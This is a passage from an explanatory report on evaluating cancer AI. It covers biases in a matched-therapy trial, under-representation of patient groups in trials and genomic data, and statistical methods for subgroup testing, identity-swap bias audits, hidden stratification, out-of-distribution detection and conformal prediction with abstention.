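Weak matches were probably another reason for the low response rates. ESMO grades the evidence for matching a genetic change to a drug, and 53% of the patients treated in MEGALiT had matches in the lower grades, which include matches supported only by laboratory work. A drug can block a growth pathway in cultured cells and still fail in a patient, just as models trained on cell lines did worse on samples from patients. The same mutation can also need different drugs in different cancers, which is why Anna takes cetuximab with encorafenib. Halfway through the trial, the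 Swedish team broadened the list of mutations that qualified for three of the drugs because too few patients had a match. Ny and colleagues think this raised the risk of choosing drugs that would not work.

### Why untreated patients make a poor comparison

MEGALiT had no randomised control group, but its patients on matched drugs lived a median of 7.4 months and its untreated patients 2.7. *The promises of precision medicine*, a commentary on the study, repeats this as an association with better survival. The comparison is biased in several ways, all in favour of the drugs:

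- None of the 33 treated patients with a recorded performance status had a score of 2 or worse, compared with 14 of 52 untreated patients.
- On their previous treatment, the untreated patients had gone a median of 2.4 months before their cancer progressed, and the treated patients 5.2 months.
- Thirteen of the 61 untreated patients had pancreatic cancer, which has a very poor prognosis. None of the treated patients did.
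- The untreated group included the six patients who had a match but became too ill to take the drug.
- The researchers counted survival from enrolment, so treated patients had to live long enough to receive their first dose.

Patients often go untreated because they are dying, so almost any treatment would look effective compared with no treatment. Patients on matched drugs lived 7.4 months, compared with 4.5 months for everyone who had no match, including those who received other treatments. The hazard ratio was 0.84, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.23. The matched group still excludes the six patients who deteriorated.

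The 50 patients who received a treatment their own doctor chose lived longest, at 11.8 months. Ny and colleagues caution that these patients may have had a better outlook, and the genetic report seems to have influenced about half of the doctors' choices. The longer survival therefore doesn't show that the doctors chose better than the genetic test.

The Swedish study is a small example of a wider problem. *Treatment According to Molecular Profiling in Relapsed/Refractory Cancer Patients*, a 2019 review, found that most studies of treatment based on tumour profiling reported better outcomes. But SHIVA, the only randomised trial in the review, found no difference in progression-free survival. Critics said SHIVA matched some patients to the wrong drugs and did not use rational drug combinations. The results of a later randomised trial, ROME, favoured matched treatment.

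## Measuring performance in small patient subgroups

A model can perform well on average but poorly for a *subgroup*, meaning patients who share a feature such as ancestry, age, tumour type or hospital. This is easiest to miss when the subgroup is small, and some groups common in clinics are rare in the data that developers use.

### Who is missing from the data

*Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) examined 329 trials that supported US cancer drug approvals from 2018 to 2024. It divided each group's share of the participants by its share of new US cases of the same cancer. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. At a ratio of 0.26, a group with 12% of the cases would make up about 3% of the participants.

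| Group | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.50 | 1.28–1.76 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.86 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Women | 0.83 | 0.78–0.88 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.44–0.57 |
| Black | 0.26 | 0.22–0.30 |

Many of these trials recruited in Europe and Asia, which probably explains part of the shortfall in Black and Hispanic patients relative to the American benchmark. Only 52% of the trials reported participants' ethnicity.

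The FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* covers 16 newly approved cancer drugs. In their main trials, 26% of participants were 65 or older and 20% were in the United States. Most of the US participants were in two trials of rare tumours, and for the other 14 drugs the US share was about 9%. Five of the drugs treat only lung cancer, and about 1% of the 666 people in their trials were Black.

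Cancer trials also include few patients from much of the world. *Race and trial region changes in cancer clinical trials* (Hirano, Hanada and Maeda, 2026) reports that Europe supplied 41% of participants in trials for approvals from 2021 to 2024, North America 31% and Asia 20%, which leaves about 8% for everywhere else. The researchers could find the necessary data for only 92 of 171 eligible approvals. *A silent gap* cites projections that nearly 75% of cancer deaths will occur in low- and middle-income countries by 2030.

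Frail patients (those with a performance status of 2 or worse, who are too unwell to work) rarely get into trials. Iannantuono, Floudas and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance status eligibility requirements and enrollment characteristics in cancer clinical trials* that the share of trials admitting them fell from 43.2% in 2009–2013 to 17.5% in 2019–2023. In colorectal cancer, four of 13 trials admitted them, and they made up 3.3% of the participants, compared with 29% of people with colon cancer in general.

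Genomic collections have similar gaps. TCGA, the source of many pathology datasets, has 10,678 patients of known ancestry. Carrot-Zhang, Chambwe and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Genetic Ancestry and Its Molecular Correlates in Cancer*, classed 8,836 of them (83%) as mainly European, 669 as East Asian, 651 as African and 27 as South Asian. These patients have 33 types of cancer among them. *MicroRNAs and Cancer Racial Disparities* reports that only five types have more than 50 non-Hispanic Black patients and none has more than 50 Hispanic patients. *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?* reports that the newer Human Tumor Atlas Network is also more than 78% European.

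For a tester, the number of patients in a subgroup matters more than their share of the sample, so proportionate recruitment is not enough. A perfectly representative sample of 1,000 people contains only 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Ethnic minorities were not under-represented among cancer patients in England's 100,000 Genomes Project, but the analysis of inherited variants included 453 patients of African ancestry and 11,955 of European ancestry (Nguyen, Tallman and colleagues, 2025, *Equity in cancer genomics in the UK*). The health service's method flagged a potentially harmful variant in 5.3% of the patients of African ancestry and 2.2% of those of European ancestry. Some of this difference may be real, but Nguyen and colleagues also call for reference databases that better represent genetic diversity.

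### What an average hides

Suppose a tester scores a model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom belong to a subgroup. The model gives acceptable advice to 870 of the other 950 (91.6%) but to only 30 of the 50 (60%), so its overall accuracy is 90%. If it had given acceptable advice to 46 of the 50, its overall accuracy would have been 91.6%. The 16 additional failures affect about a third of the subgroup but lower overall accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

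The 95% confidence interval for 30 correct out of 50 runs from about 46% to 72%. Even the top of this range is far below the majority's 91.6%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But its size is uncertain, because the model's error rate for these patients could be anywhere from just over a quarter to more than half. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 50 patients, so testing thousands more from the majority would hardly help.

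| Patients in subgroup | 95% interval if 80% of the advice is correct | Highest plausible harm rate if nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 26% |
| 30 | 63–90% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 67–89% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 75–84% | 1.0% |

The last column matters because testers who see no harm may take that as proof of safety. If a model's advice harms a share h of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − h)ⁿ. With a true harm rate of 10% and 30 patients, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The column gives the value of h at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but the smallest groups, 3/n gives nearly the same value.

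### How many patients it takes to compare benefits

Finding out whether a treatment helps one group more than another takes far more patients than finding out whether it works. In a trial with N patients split equally between two arms, the variance of the estimated effect is 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. If a share f of the patients belong to the subgroup, the difference in effect between them and the rest has a variance of

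4σ²/(fN) + 4σ²/((1 − f)N) = (4σ²/N) × 1/(f(1 − f))

The last factor is how many times larger the trial must be to detect a difference as big as the overall effect. It is 4 for two equal groups, about 11 if the subgroup is 10% of the patients, and 21 if it is 5%.

If 500 patients are enough to detect an overall benefit of 10 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference in benefit between two subgroups takes 2,000 patients if the subgroups are equal in size and about 5,600 if one is 10% of the total. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many patients in each case. For survival, the same multipliers apply to the number of events, not patients.

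*Oversampling* means deliberately including a larger share of subgroup patients than would occur naturally. If the investigators in this example recruited equal numbers from both groups, they would again need only 2,000 patients instead of 5,600. Oversampling is even easier in a test on past records, where a hospital can include every eligible patient from the subgroup and a random sample of the others. The overall score then needs reweighting so that, for example, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the clinic's patients counts for 5% of the average, even if it supplied half the test cases.

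### A procedure for testing subgroups

1. Before seeing any results, name the subgroups and the reason for each one. Say how the hospital recorded them, because race in a medical record is not the same as genetic ancestry. (Subgroups that nobody has labelled need other methods.)
2. Decide how large a gap would matter, then count the patients and events in each subgroup. If there are too few to detect such a gap, oversample or add hospitals.
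3. Report the number of patients, correct answers, dangerous answers and unusable answers in every subgroup, with intervals. Include the subgroups that are too small to interpret, and show patients with missing labels separately.
4. Compare the subgroups directly with each other. For treatment benefit, this means an interaction test.
5. Limit the number of formal tests, and report how many there were.
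6. If there is a gap, check whether it remains among patients with the same tumour type, stage and hospital.

Step 5 is needed because chance alone can produce gaps between subgroups. If a tester compares 20 subgroups and the model works equally well in all of them, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Nguyen and colleagues used it when comparing recruitment across cancer types.

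Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real performance gaps between subgroups harder to detect, which is a serious drawback when a missed gap could harm patients. A tester can correct only the few comparisons that will support a public claim, and treat the other results as possible gaps to check in new patients. Even a single clearly dangerous recommendation needs investigating, whatever the P value.

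### Borrowing strength from other patients

A *hierarchical model* estimates all the subgroups together and pulls each result towards the average, most strongly for the smallest subgroups. Suppose an AI system's accuracy averages 85%, and its true accuracy varies between subgroups with a standard deviation of 5 points. In one subgroup, it is right for 14 of 20 patients (70%), with a standard error of about 10 points. The subgroup's result gets a weight of 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2 and the average gets the rest, so the estimate is 85 − 0.2 × 15 = 82%. If the system had been right for 140 of 200 patients, the subgroup's weight would be about 0.7 and the estimate about 74%.

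Borrowing from other subgroups assumes that, before seeing the data, the tester had no reason to expect this subgroup to do better or worse than the others. Suppose all 20 patients came from a laboratory that uses an unfamiliar stain. Results from other laboratories would then be a poor guide to how the system performs on these patients, and the adjusted figure of 82% could hide a serious failure. The spread between subgroups is also hard to estimate when there are only a few of them. Testers should therefore always publish the raw count, 14 of 20, beside the adjusted figure.

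Researchers can also combine small subgroups from several trials. *Impact of ECOG performance status 2 participants on outcomes* pooled 36 trials that admitted frail patients. The hazard ratio for progression-free survival was 0.45 in frail patients (interval 0.30 to 0.69) and 0.52 in fitter patients (0.41 to 0.66), with a P value of 0.59 for the difference. This is some evidence that the treatments work in frail patients too. But dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.87, with an interval from about 0.54 to 1.40, so the relative benefit could still be considerably larger or smaller in frail patients. Trial participants may also be healthier than other patients with the same ECOG score, which could partly explain why Orcutt and colleagues found much smaller gains for high-risk patients in ordinary clinics.

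### Comparing cancer AI across demographic groups

Researchers use several comparisons to check whether a model treats groups equally, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

| Comparison | What a gap shows | What remains open if there is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance in each group | The advice matches the reference answer less often for one group | Whether the reference answers were equally good for both groups |
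| Forecasts against outcomes in each group | The model predicts prognosis less well for one group | Whether it predicts benefit from treatment |
| Treatment effect by test result, in each group of a randomised trial | The test predicts benefit better in one group | Whether the trial was large enough to find a gap |
| The same case with a different identity | The patient's label changes the advice | Whether the advice works for real patients in the group |

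Equal concordance can hide unequal care, for example if the tumour board used to undertreat older patients and the model copies it.

About 29.3% of pathology AI systems perform unequally by sex, race or age, according to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. This suggests that gaps are common, but the percentage depends on how large a difference has to be to count as a gap and how many patients were in each group. The percentage also doesn't show how many of the gaps would change a patient's treatment.

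A gap in performance between races can be a gap between hospitals, because pathology slides carry traces of where they came from. If one hospital treats most of the Black patients in a dataset and also has an unusual scanner, a tester needs to compare Black and white patients within that hospital before attributing the gap to race or the scanner.

Removing race from the data does not necessarily make a model fairer. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* studied a program that reads pathology reports and identifies where a cancer began. The researchers deleted the parts of its internal representation most closely linked to both race and cancer site. Accuracy and fairness barely changed, apparently because information about race was spread throughout the representation.

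It also helps to measure how much doctors' performance varies between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with radiologists and found that the model's performance varied more between demographic groups. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients, Black patients and Black women. Separate tables for race and sex could have hidden the result for Black women. A cancer hospital could make the same comparison by having a second tumour board review a sample of cases from each group.

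### Artera's results in African American men

Artera's prostate models had an unusual advantage because their data came from publicly funded trials, which tend to recruit more Black patients. The company says about 20% of the patients in the development data for its short-term hormone therapy test were African American. Among trials behind US cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2018, Black patients made up 9.0% of participants in government-sponsored trials and 2.9% in industry-sponsored ones, according to figures cited in *Examining the Representation of Minority Race and Ethnicity Groups*.

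Mack Roach, an oncologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues applied Artera's prognostic model to 5,708 men from five trials. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that 948 of them were African American. Artera's announcement, *Journal of Clinical Oncology Publishes Significant Evidence in Advancing Racial Equity*, says the study found no evidence of algorithmic bias.

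That is a good result for a prognostic model, and 948 is a large number for this kind of comparison. But a hospital should ask how many of the 948 were also in the model's training data. It should also ask for the size of the gap and its interval, because a study with too few events can miss bias.

The study also doesn't show that the hormone therapy test works equally well for African American men, because that test is meant to predict who benefits from treatment. In RTOG 9408, the interaction between test result and treatment had a P value of 0.01 among all 1,594 men. If a fifth of them were African American, the standard error in that group would be about √5, or 2.2, times as large. The same difference in benefit would then give a P value of about 0.25. One trial of this size therefore can't settle whether African American men with a negative result can safely skip hormone therapy.

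Results from another trial, RTOG 9902, show how easily small numbers can mislead. *External Validation of a Digital Pathology-based Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Architecture* tested a prognostic model on 318 patients from the trial, and a poster by Artera (2023) reports the results by race.

| Group | Men | Events | P value for the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 83 | 5 | 0.06 |
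| Others | 234 | 37 | <0.001 |

The score may predict outcomes just as well for African American men, despite the weaker P value. With 37 events instead of five, their standard error would have been about √(37/5), or 2.7, times smaller, and an association of the same strength would have been highly significant. But five events are too few to establish that the score works equally well in both groups, because one or two different outcomes could change the estimate considerably.

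### Giving a model the same case with a different patient

Testers can check a language model without finding more patients. In an *identity-swap test*, they submit the same case several times and change only the patient's race, sex, income or another label. For example, the model should recommend the same regimen for Anna's case as written and for a version with a man's name and male pronouns.

The largest studies so far are about general medicine. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models sometimes changed their advice even when the clinical details were identical. Patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often got recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and high-income patients more often got advanced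 scans, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. These patterns remained after correction for multiple testing.

A study of pain treatment tested ten models on 1,000 cases of acute pain, some caused by cancer, with 34 variations of each. According to a summary by the oncologist Yan Leyfman, in *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, the models often recommended more or stronger opioids for marginalised groups, yet also labelled these patients as high-risk. The test shows that the models were inconsistent, but not which advice was right. Strong opioids may be appropriate for severe cancer pain, in which case the patients who weren't offered them were the ones treated badly.

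None of these studies asked for a cancer regimen, so a hospital would have to run its own test on tumour board cases. Recent work suggests how to build one:

1. Start with a version that gives no demographic information, then add one label at a time, as in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026).
2. Leave out cases where the swap would change the medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) did not swap sex in cases involving pregnancy or the prostate, testicles, ovaries or cervix.
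3. Add a control swap that should make no difference. *EQUITRIAGE* replaced some names with others from the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah.
4. Run every version several times, because answers vary from run to run.
5. Count the changes in each direction.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs of cases. In 70 pairs it recommends chemotherapy only for the man, and in 30 only for the woman. Its advice changed in 10% of pairs, with a net difference of 4 percentage points in favour of chemotherapy for men. A hundred coin tosses would almost never split as unevenly as 70–30. If the split had been 50–50, the advice would have changed just as often without favouring either sex. If the control swap also changed about 10% of the answers, ordinary inconsistency could explain how often the advice changed, but not the 70–30 split.

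Identity swaps have two main limits. A tester can change a word in a case summary but can't change a patient's ancestry on a biopsy slide, so the test suits language models better than image-based ones. Adding the word "Black" to a tidy case summary also doesn't reproduce the records of real Black patients. Those patients may have had fewer tests or a later diagnosis, so a model can pass every swap and still do worse on their records.

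### When a different recommendation is justified

Some differences in advice are medically justified. A pregnant patient may need to avoid a drug that would harm the fetus, and a frail patient may need a gentler regimen. The tester must decide which differences are acceptable, preferably before seeing the model's answers. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged that 91% of the paired answers should not have differed, and found bias at a pooled rate of 26%. The rate varied significantly between graders, so one grader's judgement is not enough.

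Income is a difficult case because a patient without insurance may be unable to see a specialist next week, so sending her to an emergency department could be sensible. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) studied how models' advice changed with the patient's ZIP code when the symptoms stayed the same. It gives four reasons why concerns about insurance don't justify that change. A ZIP code describes an area, not a patient's own circumstances. The model never disclosed its assumption, so nobody could correct it. The patient had asked a medical question, not a financial one. The symptoms suggested raised pressure in the skull and needed urgent attention in any patient.

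The last reply is specific to that case, but the first two also apply to cancer treatment. If Anna tells her doctor that she can't travel to the hospital every two weeks, a regimen with fewer visits may be right for her, and the model should give that reason. If the model instead guesses from her address that she can't travel, she could lose the better treatment without anyone knowing why.

Ancestry can be linked to biology, but measuring the biology directly is usually more informative. Once the laboratory has found BRAF V600E in Anna's tumour, it no longer matters how common that mutation is in her ethnic group. Carrot-Zhang and colleagues initially found different rates of TP53 and PIK3CA mutations in patients of African and European ancestry across cancers. These differences were no longer significant after they accounted for tumour subtype, though differences in a few other genes remained.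 *Patient-Level KRAS G12C Prevalence among Hispanic/Latino and Non-Hispanic White Patients* analysed lung tumour types separately for a similar reason, and warns against treating recorded race as genetic ancestry.

The same applies to side effects. Inherited variants in a gene called DPYD can make fluorouracil, one of the drugs in FOLFOX, dangerously toxic. Some of these variants are more common in certain populations, but a model that lowers the dose because of a patient's race uses race as a proxy for variants that a doctor can find by testing the patient's DNA.

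When swapping a detail such as a patient's income or age changes the advice, testers can add the fact that might justify the change to both versions of the case and run them again. For income, they could state that both patients have insurance and can attend every appointment. For age, they could give both patients the same performance status and kidney function. If the advice still differs, that fact doesn't explain the difference, which needs another medical justification.

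## Handling patient groups absent from the data

Testing a model in a subgroup takes patients from that subgroup and a label to find them by. Sometimes one or both are missing.

| Situation | Example in cancer | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are in the data, but nobody labelled them | Colorectal tumours with a few RAS-mutant cells that routine tests miss | Search for groups in which the model does badly |
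| The data contain no such patients | Black patients, in a trial of 19 White and two Asian people | State why results should carry over, then gather evidence |
| The group did not exist when developers trained the model | People whose cancer has grown after a newly approved first treatment | Flag or withhold advice until there are new data |

The RAS and ancestry examples come from one trial. In *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib* (2015), Kopetz, Desai and colleagues gave vemurafenib, an older BRAF-blocking drug, to 21 people with Anna's mutation and cancer. Standard tests had found no KRAS mutation in any of the 16 tumours with results. A far more sensitive test then found KRAS or NRAS mutations in nine of the 16 tumours it could assess, at a median of 0.21% of the gene copies. A model trained on the standard test results would classify all these tumours as RAS-normal.

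The same researchers implanted a patient's tumour in mice and treated it with a similar drug. KRAS mutations rose from under 0.1% of gene copies to more than 40% as the tumours became resistant. A new drug can therefore produce kinds of tumour that are rare in older records. The FDA first approved Anna's combination in 2024, so a model trained on records up to 2023 would have almost no examples of patients who need a second treatment after it.

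### Finding groups that nobody labelled

*Hidden stratification* means that a model's performance varies between groups that the data don't identify. A model might advise well on colon cancer overall but badly whenever the pathology report came from one laboratory, and the data might not record which laboratory wrote each report.

Discovery methods search for such groups automatically. One of them, DOMINO, works roughly like this:

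1. A separate model, trained for some other purpose, turns each case into a list of numbers that describes its general appearance.
2. The tester adds the tested model's prediction and the correct answer.
3. A clustering program groups cases that are similar in all these respects. Cases that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way tend to end up together.
4. The tester assigns fresh cases to the clusters, measures performance in each, and looks for what the members of a bad cluster have in common.

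In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart. They left the correct answer out of step 2 so the method could also run on new patients without a diagnosis. They formed 15 clusters on one set of about 22,000 images and measured performance on another. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across clusters (the abstract gives 0.90 as the top figure), compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across labelled groups such as age, sex and race. In one cluster, which included many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts.

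Part of the wider range comes from the method, because the clusters depend on the model's predictions. If the model classified every image in a cluster as positive, the cluster's sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero, however good the model was. The worst cluster was close to this, with 98% sensitivity and 2% specificity. Its accuracy was 61%, about the same as the share of its patients who had an enlarged heart.

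Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real data, so the researchers tested the method by planting some. They added two artefacts to the X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. In the training data, each appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. The discovery program had no information about the artefacts, but it separated all four combinations. An ordinary analysis that grouped the images by one artefact missed the much larger gaps caused by the other. This is good evidence that the method finds strong shortcuts, which are easier to find than subtle ones.

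The clusters also depend on the model used in step 1. Four of the 15 clusters were linked to lung disease when the model was trained on biomedical images and text, but none were when it was a general-purpose model. Nothing in the patients' records explained some of the clusters. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in badly served clusters to a specialist even when nobody can say what those patients have in common.

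Finding a group can help developers fix the model because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, methods for improving performance in the worst-off group typically assume the groups are already known. Bissoto and colleagues retrained their model to do better on a cluster of X-rays, many of which showed pacemakers. Balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

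These results concern diagnosis and are not evidence about treatment choice. To look for hidden groups that differ in treatment benefit, a tester would have to compare the arms of a randomised trial within each cluster. Splitting BREAKWATER's 479 patients into 15 clusters would leave about 16 patients per arm in each cluster. Looking for hidden groups is therefore more practical when testing concordance and survival forecasts than when testing treatment benefit.

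### When there are no patients to measure

Statistics from the patients in a dataset cannot measure how well a model performs for a group absent from it. If the model is right for 90% of 10,000 patients, its accuracy in an absent group could be 95% or 20%, and the 10,000 results would be the same. Testing another 10,000 patients from the same groups would not show which figure is correct.

Training a separate model for each group doesn't solve this either. *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models need plenty of data from each group and can't adapt to combinations of features absent from their training data.

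Any claim about an absent group rests on an assumption that patients with the same measured features get the same benefit, whichever group they belong to. Let τ(x) be the average benefit for patients with features x, and p(x) the share of the new group with those features. Under the assumption,

benefit in the new group = Σ τ(x) × p(x)

Suppose a trial found a gain of 12 percentage points in fit patients and 4 in frail ones, and 90% of its patients were fit. The average gain was 11.2 points. For a new group that is half frail, weighting the two gains equally gives an estimated average gain of 8 points.

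The calculation is impossible if the trial had no frail patients, because there is then no estimate of τ(x) for them. It also gives the wrong answer if an unmeasured feature changes the drug's effect and is more common in the new group. Nobody can detect this second problem from the trial data, so evidence that the result applies to the new group has to come from biology or from new patients.

### BRAF V600E in three cancers

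The BRAF V600E mutation keeps a growth signal switched on. About half of melanoma patients with the mutation respond to the drug vemurafenib, which gave reason to hope that it would also work in other cancers driven by the same mutation.

Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, tested whether the drug's results in melanoma carried over to other cancers. They used a basket trial, which gives one treatment to people with different cancers that share a mutation. Eight of the 19 lung cancer patients responded. Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours*, report that a larger lung cohort later had a response rate of 37.1%. The melanoma result had carried over fairly well to lung cancer.

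Vemurafenib's success against BRAF-mutated melanoma did not carry over to colorectal cancer with the same mutation, although experiments on cell lines had suggested it would. Only one of the 21 patients in the trial by Kopetz and colleagues responded. The drug's level in their blood after the first dose was similar to that in melanoma patients, so they weren't absorbing less of it.

The explanation was that cancer cells can survive BRAF inhibition by signalling through EGFR, which cetuximab blocks for Anna. *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) found this in colon cancer cells but not in melanoma cells, which have little EGFR. When the researchers made melanoma cells produce more EGFR, those cells became resistant too.

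| Cancer with a BRAF V600 mutation | Treatment | Responded |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Vemurafenib | About 50% |
| Lung | Vemurafenib | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Colorectal, Kopetz and colleagues | Vemurafenib | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Colorectal, Hyman and colleagues | Vemurafenib | 0 of 10 |
| Colorectal, Hyman and colleagues | Vemurafenib and cetuximab | 1 of 26 (4%) |

A model trained on melanoma, with the mutation as its main input, would have predicted about a 50% chance that Anna would respond to vemurafenib. Adding EGFR as an input might not have corrected the prediction. Kopetz and colleagues found no link between response and EGFR in the tumour before treatment, but only one patient responded, so they had little chance of finding a link.

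Knowing the mechanism also wasn't enough to predict how well a combination would work. One of 26 heavily treated patients responded to vemurafenib plus cetuximab, though about half had some tumor shrinkage. The 61% response rate in BREAKWATER came later, with a different BRAF drug, added chemotherapy, and patients who had not been treated for metastatic disease.

Before the trials, the arguments for lung cancer and colorectal cancer looked much alike, but it took few patients to tell them apart. If the true response rate in colorectal cancer had been 50%, the chance of seeing at most one response in 21 patients would have been about 1 in 95,000.

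### Detecting unfamiliar patients

While evidence is missing, a system can at least avoid giving confident advice to patients unlike those in its data:

1. Check whether the patient's data look like the development data. If they don't, stop.
2. Otherwise, produce a set of plausible answers with a stated chance of including the correct one.
3. If the set contains several answers or none, withhold the recommendation.
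4. Refer the case to a named specialist or board, with the reason.

The check in step 1 can start with simple rules, such as a list of the cancers, stages and drugs in the development data. Software can then measure how far a patient's slide or record is from the nearest ones in the training data, and flag the patient if that distance is larger than it is for, say, 99% of held-out patients.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, built a system with all these safeguards around models that distinguish two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. They also tested it with 631 slides from cancers of other organs. Without the safeguards, the models often labelled these slides as one of the two lung cancers. The full system reliably caught them before they could be mislabelled, and its error rate was the same as when it received only lung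 slides.

However, tumours from the wrong organ are a fairly easy test. A detector compares inputs and doesn't predict whether a drug will work. If a model's only input were the BRAF mutation, Anna would look identical to a melanoma patient and the detector wouldn't flag her. It could also flag patients whose advice would have been fine, just because their images came from a new scanner.

### Prediction sets with stated coverage

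*Conformal prediction* turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers. Its *coverage* is the share of patients whose set includes the correct answer. For 90% coverage, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 *calibration* patients whose correct answers are known and whose data played no part in training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. High scores mark the model's worst misses.
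3. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest as the threshold. With n patients and a permitted error rate of α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible answer, and keep those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. For a lung tumour with probabilities of 95% and 5% for the two types, the set contains only the more likely type, but at 70% and 30% it contains both, which is equivalent to "don't know".

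The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient's score with the other 99. If she comes from the same population as those patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct answer. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets.

The "correct answer" for a treatment recommendation has to be something testers can observe, such as the tumour board's choice or whether the tumour shrank on the drug given. A set of recommended treatments that includes the board's choice 90% of the time may include the best treatment less often.

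### Why 90% coverage can fail in a new group

The coverage guarantee is an average over patients like those used for calibration. Suppose 90% of them belong to a group with 93% coverage and 10% to a group with 63%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 63 = 90%, which is the guaranteed level. Coverage would be 78% at a hospital where half the patients belong to the second group, and 63% at a clinic that treats only that group.

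On familiar data, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found coverage of 95–97% in breast cancer tasks with a 95% target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) also found that coverage held on familiar images, but that it failed when the researchers changed only the mix of diagnoses.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for kidney disease whose prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer for 90% of patients. The sets did so for 97% of patients in the original population but only 22–25% in a new one. Two of the models still gave at least 99% of the new patients a single answer, which would have looked precise to a doctor, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

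Testers can reweight the calibration patients to match a new hospital's mix, an approach that *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) discusses. They can also calibrate each group separately. Both methods need patients from the group. The formula in step 3 needs at least 9 for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95%. With fewer, coverage is guaranteed only if the set lists every possible answer.

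Nine calibration patients are also too few to be reliable. Even with ten, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and true coverage will be below 85% in about 20% (0.85¹⁰) of such samples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) found almost the same figure, 19%, for small calibration sets of colon tissue images.

### What abstention costs

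With coverage set at 95%, Zhang and colleagues' lung cancer system gave no answer for about 15 patients, and its misclassifications fell from 14 to fewer than four. Having a pathologist review those 15 cases is worthwhile because it prevents about ten errors.

The trade-off between fewer errors and fewer usable answers is worse for unusual patients. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* tested a system that detects prostate cancer in biopsies. In atypical tissue, flagging unreliable predictions cut errors from 44 (25%) to three (2%), but the system flagged 143 predictions (80%), compared with 22% on familiar samples. Only about 36 atypical samples got a usable answer. If the three errors were among them, about 8% of those answers were wrong.

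Testers should report, for each group, how often the system recommends a treatment and how often those recommendations are wrong. A system that abstains for most patients in a group may be safe for them but not very useful. Some models also fail to request missing test results, which is different from abstaining.

The referral needs a reason because the next step depends on it. If two regimens are equally plausible, Anna's own board can choose. If the development data included nobody with her type of tumour, the board may need advice from a centre that treats more patients like her. That centre may also have little evidence, and a clinical trial could then be the best option. A hospital should also measure how long referrals take, since patients with advanced cancer can deteriorate within weeks.

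### Restricting use to tested groups

Switching a model off for everyone outside the tested groups protects those patients from unmeasured risks and gives developers a reason to collect the missing data. But some groups are so small that they may never get an adequate test. Lefkovits and colleagues note that rare cancers together make up almost a quarter of cancer cases worldwide, and argue that choosing drugs by the organ where a cancer began has left these patients behind.

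How much patients lose from restricting the model's use depends on what they would get instead. They lose little at a hospital with an experienced tumour board and more at a small hospital without one, but the small hospital is also less likely to notice bad advice from the model.

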